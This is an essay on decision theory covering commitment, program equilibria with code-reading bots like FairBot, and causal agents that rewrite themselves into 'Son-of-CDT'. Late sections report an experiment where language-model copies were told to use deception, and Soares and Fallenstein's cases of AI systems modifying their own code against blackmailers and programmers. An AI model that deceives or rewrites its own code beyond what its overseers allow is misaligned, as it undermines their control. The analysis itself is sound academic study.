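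Gauthier also considered people who can read one another only imperfectly. Suppose half of them are constrained maximisers. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and let *q* be the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one into cooperating. On the same payoffs, constrained maximisers average 1 + *p* − *q*/2 and straightforward ones average 1 + 2*q*. Constrained maximisers therefore do better only if *p* is more than two and a half times *q*.

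So far this resembles DiGiovanni's argument, since the disposition is worth having because of its effect on how others behave. But Gauthier also held that if the disposition is rational, the cooperation it produces is rational and voluntary too. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) doubts that Gauthier can consistently hold all of this. The disposition might be a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion induced by hypnosis, that makes a person cooperate whatever she wants at the time. Acquiring the mechanism was then rational, but the cooperation itself is neither voluntary nor fully rational. Alternatively, the disposition might be a new preference for cooperating with people who share that preference. Her cooperation is then voluntary and rational, but nothing constrains her, because she is doing what she most wants. MacIntosh thinks this second reading of Gauthier is the better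 one.

MacIntosh also worries that once the other player has moved first and cooperated, the same reasoning that led an agent to acquire the disposition would lead her to drop it. The disposition has to be permanent to be useful, because otherwise nobody would trust it, but that shows only that she would be glad, beforehand, to be unable to drop it. Someone who defends commitments on causal grounds can accept this conclusion, since he only needs the mechanism to hold. It is a bigger problem for Gauthier, because he wanted to show that reasonable people comply with morality of their own free will.

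McClennen's alternative is "resolute choice", in which an agent carries out a plan because it resolved to, with nothing forcing it. A resolute agent's preferences depend on context, including its earlier plans. A resolute hitchhiker prefers to pay when he reaches the city, even though he would still rather have the $1,000, other things equal. McClennen thinks it is perhaps misleading to call such an agent a constrained maximiser, because it never acts against its preferences at the time of choice. A causal decision theorist can agree that such preferences would be useful and still ask how an agent that lacks them would acquire them.

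MacAskill's "global CDT" turns Parfit's idea of rational irrationality into a general method. It applies the causal test to dispositions, rules and characters as well as to acts, so it can favour a disposition to one-box while still recommending the act of two-boxing. Schmied objects that the method cannot reproduce all of FDT's recommendations, though a causal decision theorist would not count that as a fault. For example, an agent that has already seen tails in counterfactual mugging, and judges dispositions by what it now knows, will find a disposition to pay as pointless as paying.

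### Agents that cannot bind themselves

In 2004 the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued that agents who cannot bind themselves can end up badly off without being irrational. One of their cases involves no predictor. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) presents it with numbers. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, she must leave Eden and loses 10 units.

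Eve thinks her decision about one piece has no effect on her decisions about the others. Whatever she does with the rest, one more piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so she should take it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she eats the whole apple and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused it all. If she could bind herself to stop after ten pieces, she would get 99.9% of the apple and stay in Eden.

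Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that Eve does badly because she can't bind herself, and that neither her reasoning nor decision theory is at fault. Meacham objects that being able to bind herself would put her in a different situation, one with more options. Omniscience would help her too, but that doesn't excuse a theory for the advice it gives to people who aren't omniscient. Meacham would accept the excuse if no rule could do better without binding, but he can describe one that does.

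His "cohesive decision theory" tells agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do if they could. It evaluates whole strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face:

CoEU(strategy) = Σ ic(w : strategy) × iu(w)

Here w ranges over the ways the world might be, and iu(w) is the utility the agent initially gave to w. The term ic(w : strategy) is the probability the agent's initial beliefs give to w on the supposition that it follows the strategy. That supposition can be causal or evidential. The agent then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to its current problem, which requires no foresight, willpower or earlier promise. This makes the theory very similar to an updateless one, although it has no equivalent of subjunctive dependence.

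Meacham points out that in Newcomb's problem, even a causal agent that can bind itself perfectly will take both boxes if the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born.

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, tries to derive one-boxing from CDT without a separate binding device. He starts with a puzzle: a scientist offers someone $10,000 for intending, by midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of misery but no lasting harm. A brain scan determines the payment, so by noon there is no longer any reason to drink. Spohn argues that the person should decide to drink before midnight, and that a real decision includes a refusal to reconsider. This decision causes both the favourable scan and the drinking, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of sickness. He likewise treats the decision to one-box in Newcomb's problem as a cause of both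 the prediction and the act.

However, the agent may hear about the boxes only when it is standing in front of them. Spohn suggests that it may then discover that it was committed to one-boxing all along, much as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account, and it does look weak, because an agent that searches its mind and finds no such commitment gets no help from being told that it might have had one.

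Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory requires no earlier commitment. It tells an agent to choose the act that successful agents in its situation are disposed to choose. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, groups it with FDT and Meacham's cohesive theory. All three ask an agent to choose deliberately what an agent that had bound itself well would do without deliberating. Schwarz himself thinks a rational agent might end up taking one box but could not rationally decide to. If it bound itself in advance, it made its decision then and is now carrying out the plan automatically.

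### What commitments cost

Wording a commitment broadly reduces the need for foresight, but the agent still has to commit itself in time, and by a mechanism that will hold. Where no contract or bet is available, it must rely on willpower, and even a small chance of lapsing can defeat the commitment. If Eve stops after ten pieces but still has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of accepting each later piece, she will almost certainly accept infinitely many. Even cohesive decision theory, which doesn't rely on a binding device, can give dangerous advice to someone who may not follow it through. Meacham describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The theory recommends going because the best strategy is to go and stay sober.

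Other people also have to believe the commitment. DiGiovanni thinks it is generally hard for agents to convince others that they will act against their usual tendencies. It may be even harder for them to prove what they would have done in circumstances that never arose, and some commitments that would help in bargaining depend on such proof.

A commitment that holds can also lock in a mistake. Schwarz illustrates this with a case called Newcomb's Revenge. The agent again sees $1,000 in a transparent box beside an opaque one, but a demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone should take both boxes here. But an agent committed to one-boxing in the original problem gets only $1,000, while one that would have two-boxed gets $1,001,000. If both predictors are infallible, the commitment earns the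 agent an extra $999,000 whenever it meets Newcomb's predictor and costs it $1,000,000 whenever it meets the demon.

Whether committing to one-box benefits the agent depends on whether it is more likely to meet Newcomb's predictor or the demon that penalizes one-boxers. One reader replied that people often reward trustworthy characters and that demons like this one are rare. That seems right about human life, though Schwarz suspected that Newcomblike problems are less common than they look, because people also care about integrity and reputation for their own sake. But the demon case doesn't help CDT's defenders argue against FDT, at least if they want their agents to commit, because FDT agents one-box in the original problem and so lose to the demon just as committed CDT agents do.

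The broader a commitment is, the more an agent stands to lose from a mistake in it. Schmied's essay invites readers to make the great commitment on a count of three. One reader reported that part of their brain started trying to, while another part was screaming that it would be extremely stupid to do so without thinking it through. An agent can limit the risk with what Meacham calls a partial strategy, which fixes its acts in some situations and leaves it free in others. But this creates gaps like the one that left the agent in the water.

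### Is this FDT under another name?

If a causal agent needs a very general commitment to match FDT's results, advocates of FDT can say that the agent adopts FDT by making it. Schmied agrees that, for practical purposes, anyone who makes the great commitment has become an FDT agent. One reader of DiGiovanni's essay argued that causal agents must either commit to acting like followers of logical decision theory or end up with fewer resources. Another reader added that if causal agents often turn themselves into FDT agents, it is fair to say that FDT is outcompeting CDT. This reader guessed that people at MIRI mainly expected convergence to happen this way.

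DiGiovanni answers that an agent can act as FDT recommends when its commitment influences other people's predictions, and act differently when it doesn't. He allows that FDT-like behaviour in every situation might be the simplest generalisation of what works in the first kind. But a causal agent gains nothing by committing to pay in a counterfactual mugging after the predictor has made her prediction.

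The great commitment requires an agent to honour even commitments that would have been good to make long ago and that nobody can respond to any longer. Schmied calls it tautologically good, but a causal agent would endorse only the part that can still affect how others treat the agent. Schmied thinks the distinction makes almost no difference to humans, because nobody has modelled their earlier selves closely enough. It could matter to an AI system if someone had kept an accurate model of an earlier version of it. Whether a general commitment is really FDT therefore depends on Son-of-CDT, the decision procedure a causal agent would write for itself if it could redesign its own.

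## Conditional commitments between agents that can read each other

Some commitments depend on what the other party does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate is safe only if the other player is bound too, so each player might promise to cooperate only with someone who has made the same promise. But if each promise takes effect only when the other does, it is not obvious that either will.

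Game theorists get around this by having players choose programs instead of actions. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other's source code and then outputs an action. Submitting a program is a commitment, because the program acts without consulting the player again. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, in which no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others stay the same. It is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, so it requires only ordinary best-response reasoning. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) suggests that program games could also model smart contracts, institutions with transparent rules, and language models acting on prompts that people have written.

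### Matching the other program's code

The economist R. Preston McAfee described a simple program of this kind in 1984, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004, used the same construction.

Suppose one player has submitted this program, with the payoffs given earlier. If the other player submits an exact copy, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If the other player submits anything else, the first player's program defects and the other player gets at most 1. Submitting the copy is therefore the best response, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once.

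The weakness is that the two programs must match character for character. If one programmer adds a comment or writes the same rule in another language, the programs defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A programmer could add a list of acceptable partners, but would have to work out in advance which programs to include.

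### Cooperation by proof

A better program would respond to what its opponent does, however the opponent's code is written. It could run the opponent to find out. But if the opponent does the same, each program runs a copy of the other, which runs a copy of the first, and so on, so neither finishes.

Barasz and colleagues instead propose a program, FairBot, that searches for a proof in ordinary arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

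It is harder to see what happens when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each seems to be waiting for the other, so one might expect both searches to fail. In fact both programs cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. The argument for two FairBots is short:

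1. If there is a proof that the second FairBot cooperates, the first will find it and cooperate. The same holds the other way round.
2. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both will cooperate. This follows from their code, and arithmetic can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can therefore prove that both cooperate.
4. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates.

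The outcome depends on which action requires a proof. A program that defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates, will by the same argument defect against its own copy.

The two FairBots need not share any code. They can be written in different programming languages and can even search for proofs in somewhat different formal systems. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, getting 3 instead of 5. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault, since we have no obligation to cooperate with many things that would "cooperate" whatever we did, such as a cold virus. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against unconditional cooperators.

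No program does best against every opponent, because for any program, somebody could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program.

FairBot, as Barasz and colleagues define it, can search through infinitely many proofs, which no computer can do. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) limited the search to proofs shorter than a fixed number of characters. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for this case and showed that two FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough. The result also holds for two different programs if each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whether two of these bounded FairBots would cooperate, and none at first reached the right answer by a valid argument.

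Finding proofs may still be impractical. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that even the finite versions might need intractably long computations. Cooper and colleagues add that if the opponent is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its output.

### Simulating the opponent and copying it

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld found a way to use simulation without the endless regress. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies whatever the simulated opponent does.

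Suppose two copies of this program meet, with ε set to 5%. The first has a 95% chance of simulating the second, the simulated second has a 95% chance of simulating the first, and so on. At every level, the program has a 5% chance of cooperating without simulating anything, which ends the chain. The chance that a chain reaches *n* simulations is 0.95 to the power *n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The average chain has 19 simulations, and fewer than 1% of chains reach 100. The innermost program cooperates, the program that ran it copies that choice, and so on outwards, so both real programs always cooperate.

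If one player submits a program that always defects, its opponent cooperates outright 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time, the opponent simulates that program and defects in return. The defector averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

A program that defects only occasionally does badly too. If it defects with probability *q*, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability 1 − (1 − ε)*q*, and the deviating player averages

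3 + 2*q* − (1 − ε)*q*(3 + *q*)

With ε at 5%, a player that defects a tenth of the time averages about 2.91, and one that defects half the time averages about 2.34. As long as ε is no more than a third, any probability of defection *q* above zero gives less than 3. This covers every program that could be submitted, since each defects against Oesterheld's with some probability, possibly zero. A program can't be written to cooperate only in simulations, because it receives the same input there as in the real game.

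This security is slightly weaker than FairBot's, because Oesterheld's program cooperates with a constant defector 5% of the time. But the program is easy to write and works against opponents that nobody can interpret. Cooper and colleagues explain its success by comparing it to a repeated game. Each simulation acts like an earlier round, so a player that defects can expect the other to defect in response, even though the real game is played only once.

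With three players, the method may never halt. If each program simulates both of the others, the number of simulations tends to double at every level. With ε at 5%, the chance that the process ever halts is at most about 5.3%. Simulating one randomly chosen opponent is enough in some games, but not in games where a player must work out who defected first to punish the right one.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. A program uses the sequence to determine how many imaginary rounds have already taken place, and simulates everyone in those earlier rounds. Because the simulated programs are always in earlier rounds, the process eventually ends.

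Without shared randomness, simulation cannot support every equilibrium that code-matching can. In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces to divide. They get 10 each if all cooperate, but a pirate who runs off with the gold while the others cooperate gets 14. The other two can hold the thief to 9, but only if both hire a lawyer. Each pirate runs its own simulations, so one may see the theft when the other does not. A pirate who defects three-quarters of the time can therefore average more than 10.

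### Too many equilibria

Tennenholtz also proved that players can reach a set of average payoffs in a program equilibrium if and only if some combination of strategies produces those payoffs and every player gets at least its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it if it responds as well as it can. The strategies may be random, but each player must randomise independently. The proof uses code-matching, in which each program plays its part if the others are exactly as expected, and otherwise punishes.

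In 2010, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a similar result, a "commitment folk theorem", for two-player games in which the players choose conditional commitments instead of programs. With a suitable set of commitments available, the players can reach any feasible payoffs in equilibrium, provided that each gets at least its minimax payoff. Players may also choose not to commit.

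In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so the theorems cover it. They also cover unequal outcomes. For example, Ann's program might defect 60% of the time if Bob's program always cooperates with hers, and defect all the time otherwise. Bob's program cooperates with exactly that program and defects against any other. Ann averages 4.2 and Bob 1.2. Bob would get at most 1 by submitting a different program, so he has no reason to change, and neither does Ann. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

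In the version of Chicken given earlier, the minimax payoff is again 1. Both drivers may swerve in equilibrium, or either may dare while the other swerves. In the Ultimatum game, every split of the $10 is an equilibrium. The theorems therefore show that readable agents can cooperate without showing that they will. If two drivers choose programs that belong to different equilibria, they may still crash.

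DiGiovanni argues that conditional commitments work well when the players already agree on which outcome to aim for, as with mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but do not settle which bargain to strike when the players prefer different outcomes. Barasz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about proof-based programs, which turn other games into coordination or bargaining problems but provide no way to solve them.

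### Whether this cooperation needs a non-causal theory

Critch concludes from his results that classical game theory and CDT are not adequate for describing programs that reason about one another's code. He imagines two FairBots running on computers in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment. Neither answer affects the other, so from a purely causal point of view each FairBot seems to have an incentive to print "defect". Critch considers this reasoning misplaced, because no program can defect against a FairBot that is cooperating with it.

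DiGiovanni replies that conditional commitments need no acausal theory, because reading another program's code is a causal process. A causal agent playing against FairBot gets 1 if it submits a program that always defects, because FairBot will read the code, fail to find a proof of cooperation, and defect. The agent gets 3 if it submits FairBot. CDT therefore recommends FairBot, since the agent's choice of code causes the other program's output.

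This seems right as an account of why players would submit such programs. Critch is describing a later moment, when the code is fixed and the programs are running. At that point no causal decision theorist is deliberating, since FairBot just carries out its rule. If a program contained a step where it reconsidered and defected, the other program could read that step too. DiGiovanni allows for a charitable reading of Critch, in which the point is that a causal agent would not reason about how its decisions logically determine its own algorithm, even if it could submit a program that cooperates.

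The two theories lead to different outcomes when an agent cannot submit anything and the other side reads the agent's reasoning. Suppose FairBot examines a causal agent that has made no commitment. The agent reasons that FairBot's answer no longer depends on anything it does, and that defecting is worth more whatever FairBot's answer is. FairBot therefore cannot prove that the agent will cooperate, so both defect and get 1. An FDT agent treats FairBot's answer as depending on its own and sees that cooperating is worth 3. If FairBot can follow that reasoning well enough to prove that the agent will cooperate, both cooperate.

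A causal agent might still cooperate with an opponent that simulates it, because it may itself be the simulation, which is the reason Neal gave for taking one box. This argument does not apply to FairBot, which can prove things about an agent without running it.

Readable code also makes FDT easier to apply. Its advocates have no general method for deciding which events depend on an agent's decision function, but there is little doubt that a program's output depends on that function if the program visibly runs it and copies the answer. FDT does not help against a program that cooperates only when the other program's text matches its own. Such a program defects against an FDT agent with different code whatever the agent decides, whereas a causal agent that is free to choose its program can submit a matching one. FDT's advocates could reasonably call this game unfair, because it rewards the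 wording of an agent's code rather than its behaviour. FDT also does not reduce the number of equilibria.

### When the code cannot be read or trusted

If neither agent can read or predict the other, a conditional program has no information about the other agent to condition on. Two causal agents in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma then both defect again. An FDT agent might still cooperate with an agent it believes to be similar, but it would have to rely on that belief instead of reading the other agent's code.

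Each agent also has to know that the code the other publishes is the code that will run. An agent that displayed FairBot and secretly ran a program that always defects would collect 5, so the temptation to cheat is as strong as it was in the original game. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial feature of their set-up. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas.

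Language models can now write and read such programs, so researchers can test some of this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could predict behaviour from code. They asked the models whether each of 239 programs written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and revealing class names removed, and 84% of the time with every name in the code scrambled. Models did worse on programs that made random choices. This task is easier than FairBot's because the opponent in the test never reacts to anything.

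Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of a match's ten stages, the models wrote new programs after seeing the opponent's previous one, and the programs played ten rounds of a game. Some copies were told simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive and purely self-interested copies took only moderate advantage of the cooperative ones.

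Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to calculate how a mixed population of the three types would evolve if the more successful types spread. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. In a more complicated game about collecting coins on a grid, the purely self-interested type took over. They describe these end points as approximate program equilibria. This property is much weaker than Tennenholtz's because the calculation compares only three sets of instructions, not every program a player might submit.

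The programs also used each other's code less as the matches went on, inspecting it most in the first stage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they soon settled on simple rules that responded to the opponent's past moves, much like tit-for-tat. Players in a repeated game can sustain cooperation this way without reading each other's code. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether such models would cooperate in a single encounter, where they could base their decision only on the opponent's code.

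## What a causal agent that rewrites itself becomes

A player that can choose which program to submit to a game might also be able to choose which program it runs from then on. A causal agent that could do this would not keep plain CDT if it expected to meet predictors. This reasoning leads easily to the argument, which Schmied calls "famous", that agents without FDT will modify themselves into agents with it.

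Soares and Fallenstein, two MIRI researchers who reject CDT, nevertheless think that this step fails. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that a causal agent would build a successor that does better than CDT but still does badly against anyone who studied the agent before it changed. Advocates of logical decision theory (LDT) call this successor Son-of-CDT.

### Rewriting at noon

Suppose a causal agent can rewrite its own code at noon. In the evening it will face two Newcomb problems with the usual sums, each set by a predictor who is right 99% of the time. The morning predictor scanned the agent at 9 a.m. and has already filled her opaque box or left it empty. The afternoon predictor will scan it at 3 p.m. Both know the agent can rewrite itself, so the morning predictor had to predict what it would become.

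At noon the agent considers what each possible successor would cause. If it writes code that one-boxes for the afternoon predictor, she will find that code at three and probably fill her box. One-boxing there is worth $990,000 on average, and two-boxing is worth $11,000. But nothing the agent writes at noon can change the morning box. If *q* is the agent's probability that the morning box is full, a successor that takes only that box gets *q* × $1,000,000 on average, and one that takes both gets $1,000 more.

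| Code written at noon | Morning predictor's problem | Afternoon predictor's problem | The agent's estimate of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | *q* × $1,000,000 + $12,000 |
| FDT | One-box | One-box | *q* × $1,000,000 + $990,000 |
| Son-of-CDT | Two-box | One-box | *q* × $1,000,000 + $991,000 |

By the agent's own reckoning, FDT is a huge improvement on CDT, but Son-of-CDT is better than FDT by $1,000. So it writes Son-of-CDT.

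An outside observer who has watched many such agents would give different figures. The morning predictor usually foresees that the successor will two-box and leaves her box empty, so the successor averages $11,000 from her problem. It averages another $990,000 from the afternoon predictor's problem, for a total of $1,001,000. An agent that ran FDT all along would one-box both times and average $1,980,000.

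Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* has a similar example, and points out that each predictor foresees the same code facing her boxes in the evening. The predictors differ only in when they looked at the agent, and a causal agent thinks it can affect only what people learn from it later. Arbital roughly describes Son-of-CDT as following LDT for correlations that arise after the rewriting and CDT for those that arose before. This rule covers every predictor the agent might meet, so the agent does not have to list them.

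By the same rule, the successor cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy made after noon but defects against one made before noon, even though the earlier copy also rewrites itself at noon and ends up with identical code. With the payoffs given earlier, the successor and the earlier copy get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

### Why the agent does not count this as a loss

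Once the agent realises that it will write a successor that two-boxes for the morning predictor, it should conclude that her box is probably empty and forecast $1,001,000, as the observer does. It agrees that FDT agents typically leave with $979,000 more, but denies that it could have had that money by writing FDT at noon. If the box is empty, writing FDT would have left it $1,000 poorer.

Arbital quotes a passage in which the philosopher James Joyce has a two-boxer called Rachel give this answer. Her friend Irene has become rich by one-boxing, and Rachel admits that she would like to be Irene's type. But she envies the million dollars that Irene had in front of her, and she can do so without thinking that Irene was right to leave the extra $1,000.

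Arbital replies that Rachel treats her type as fixed while she is still settling it, because the prediction depended on the outcome of the reasoning she is doing now. Arbital cites the writer Gary Drescher to answer the objection that the prediction lies in the past. Drescher observes that by raising a hand today, a person settles whether the universe a billion years ago was in a state that would lead to that hand going up. A causal decision theorist might accept this and still say that the money is different, because the predictor could have made a mistake and so Rachel's choice does not strictly settle what is in the box.

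The causal agent could also appeal to dominance. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that every theory has its own notion of dominance, because each imagines alternatives differently. They prefer to judge theories by how much utility agents actually get, and Son-of-CDT does worse than FDT by that test. Rachel would object that the test compares people who faced different boxes.

Without settling this, we can still assess the forecast that causal agents will turn themselves into FDT agents. At noon, the agent deciding how to rewrite itself is still a causal agent, so it will use its own standard, by which FDT is the second-best option.

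### Counterfactual mugging and the deadline for committing

Timing matters in the same way in counterfactual mugging, where the predictor pays $10,000 if a coin lands heads, but only to agents that would hand over $100 if it landed tails. LessWrong's reference page *updateless decision theory* notes that agents following CDT or EDT refuse when the predictor asks for the $100, although beforehand they would have seen the value of agreeing.

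"Beforehand" needs some care when the agent is causal. To keep the sums simple, suppose the predictor never errs.

- If she will examine the agent after noon and then toss the coin, code that pays is worth $4,950 on average, as before. The agent writes it.
- If she examined the agent in the morning but has not yet tossed the coin, her prediction is already made. Code that pays can no longer win the $10,000 and loses $100 half the time, so it costs $50 on average. The agent leaves it out.
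- If she has already shown the agent tails, code that pays simply costs $100.

The deadline is therefore the examination and not the toss. An updateless FDT agent pays in all three cases.

Over a great many muggings, the agents that pay come out ahead. But an agent that has seen tails and pays is certain to end up $100 poorer, whereas the FDT agent in the noon example usually ends the evening richer. We can call the causal agent's refusal a loss only if we count what would have happened if the coin had landed heads.

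### "Acting like" an LDT agent and being one

In the comments on *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, readers argued with DiGiovanni about the mugging. The reader who thought that causal agents must imitate LDT agents or fall behind said that a causal agent that did not know a mugging was coming would commit more broadly to paying in situations of that kind. In the reader's view, this would essentially be acting like an LDT agent.

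DiGiovanni replied that he had in mind an agent with no earlier chance to commit, and that selection does not favour paying in that case. He also disputed that an agent acts like an LDT agent when it commits to a mutually beneficial deal because of the effects of committing.

The reader then accused DiGiovanni of inconsistency. He had warned in his essay that advanced agents may bargain disastrously, but had also said that causal agents are at no disadvantage because they can commit. The reader argued that if they commit to always acting like LDT agents, the bargaining problems should disappear. DiGiovanni answered that LDT agents have bargaining problems too. The other side may not use LDT, and two agents that consult the same theory may still reach their decisions in different ways.

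In the noon example, I think the reader is right that son-of-CDT ends up with less money than FDT when there are morning predictors. I think DiGiovanni is also right that son-of-CDT has no causal reason to change any further. A causal agent with fewer resources than another kind of agent has a reason to change only if changing would cause it to have more.

Another commenter described the difference between Son-of-CDT and FDT as "typically just a technicality". Somebody else questioned whether the agent would start from CDT. Before it adopts a decision theory, an agent probably has no clear position on CDT, and the first definite theory it settles on could be a descendant of FDT. This is a good objection to treating Son-of-CDT as inevitable, since only an agent that uses causal reasoning to choose its code will write Son-of-CDT. But the objection doesn't help the self-modification argument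 for FDT much, because that argument also relies on knowing how the agent will judge its options before it has changed.

### When somebody has studied the earlier version

Schmied claims that the gap hardly matters for almost all agents, not only humans. It matters only if someone predicted the agent's earlier self precisely enough to tell whether it would later adopt FDT or just make the general commitment, and the two are very similar.

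How finely the predictor must distinguish between agents depends on the stakes. With the morning predictor, one-boxing costs $1,000, and it pays on average if agents that will adopt FDT are more than 0.1 percentage points likelier to find a full box than agents that will adopt Son-of-CDT. That requires much less than 99% accuracy, but a predictor who goes by nationality or eye colour still might not achieve it. It is also hard to think of anyone who could have told, before a person had heard of either theory, which one they would later prefer.

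One reader asked Schmied for a case in which a human would have to consider commitments from further back. Schmied's only example was cooperation with very distant agents who reason alike but can never make contact. The reader replied that this looked like an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma between similar players. Schmied agreed that the example depends on whether to count correlations at all, as EDT does, and withdrew it.

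Software is different because people can copy it exactly. Soares and Fallenstein describe a causal agent that can rewrite itself before somebody copies it. Each copy then has another chance to do so before they play a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Before the copying, the agent would make itself cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. If it misses that chance, neither copy will make the change later, even though their goals are the same as the original agent's, because each regards the other's decision as independent of its own.

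Soares and Fallenstein agree with CDT that a programmer who can alter only one of the two copies should make it defect, because the other copy will carry on as before. They think CDT is wrong to treat a copy's decision to rewrite itself the same way, because the other copy is going through identical reasoning.

Their most worrying case is Retro Blackmail. An honest researcher has an AI system's original source code and is very good at predicting what the system will do. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million. He is cautious, so he will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. After he obtains the code but before he decides, the system can modify itself so that it will always refuse to pay.

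A causal system turns this down. It reasons that the researcher is studying a separate instance of it, whose choices it cannot affect. If that instance makes itself refuse, the researcher never releases the virus and the system doesn't need the modification. If the instance does not, the researcher releases the virus anyway, and a system that has made itself refuse loses $150 million instead of $100 million. So the modification can only do harm. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the system might pay as much as $49 million to avoid it. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An FDT system would expect the instance to decide as it does, so it would make itself refuse, and the researcher would leave it alone.

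Making CDT updateless doesn't fix this. Soares and Fallenstein say that a causal agent that chose whole policies would refuse to pay in an ordinary blackmail case, but would still give in to Retro Blackmail because it treats the instance's behaviour as separate from its own. Anyone who keeps an early copy of an AI system, or training records good enough to reconstruct one, could be in the researcher's position, and so could the system's programmers. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with programmers who know its workings well enough to predict its choice 90% of the time. If the programmers cooperate exactly when they predict cooperation, the agent averages 2.7 by cooperating and 1.4 by defecting, on the payoffs given earlier. Son-of-CDT defects if the programmers gained this knowledge before it was written.

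An agent can narrow the gap by rewriting itself early. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (updateless decision theory) describes a successor of this kind as the result of using the earliest opportunity to commit to the best policy. But even an agent that rewrites itself immediately cannot change the code it started with. A causal designer who has not yet written that code will cause whatever later readers find in it, even in its original version, so she has an ordinary causal reason to build a system that refuses to pay in Retro Blackmail. The gap would then be confined to predictions that people made before she wrote the code.

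### Whether FDT is the only stable end point

Soares and Fallenstein call CDT "unstable under reflection", meaning that an agent using it to choose a decision theory would choose a different one. Arbital gives the example of a CDT agent that expects to meet Newcomb's predictor. Early in the morning, the agent might pay $100, or even $100,000, for an assistant to stand by and threaten to shoot it if it takes both boxes. An hour later, after the predictor has made its prediction, the agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away, even if it believed that the predictor had foreseen this and left the opaque box empty.

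Son-of-CDT doesn't have this problem. Soares and Fallenstein describe a successor that permanently follows the policy that looked best by the causal comparisons available at the moment of rewriting. If our agent gets another chance to rewrite itself at three o'clock, it will judge the options as it would have at noon and find that it already has the code it wants. Son-of-CDT is therefore a stable end point, but it differs from FDT because it will keep two-boxing against morning predictors indefinitely.

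There are many such end points. *Disentangling four motivations* says that the successor's commitments depend on what the original agent would have endorsed when it modified itself. A causal agent that rewrites itself at eleven will one-box against a predictor who scans it at half past eleven, but one that waits until noon will not. The end point also depends on the starting theory. Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is unstable for similar reasons. But an EDT agent in the noon example would one-box for both predictors, because its choice of code would be good evidence of what the morning predictor had foreseen, which is all EDT requires.

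Stability is also easy to achieve. Arbital gives the example of Alphabetical Decision Theory, which always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. An agent using it would choose it over Causal and Logical Decision Theory. Arbital therefore also argues that LDT agents need no false beliefs and that they do well in a wider range of problems, which brings back the dispute over whether Rachel has lost anything.

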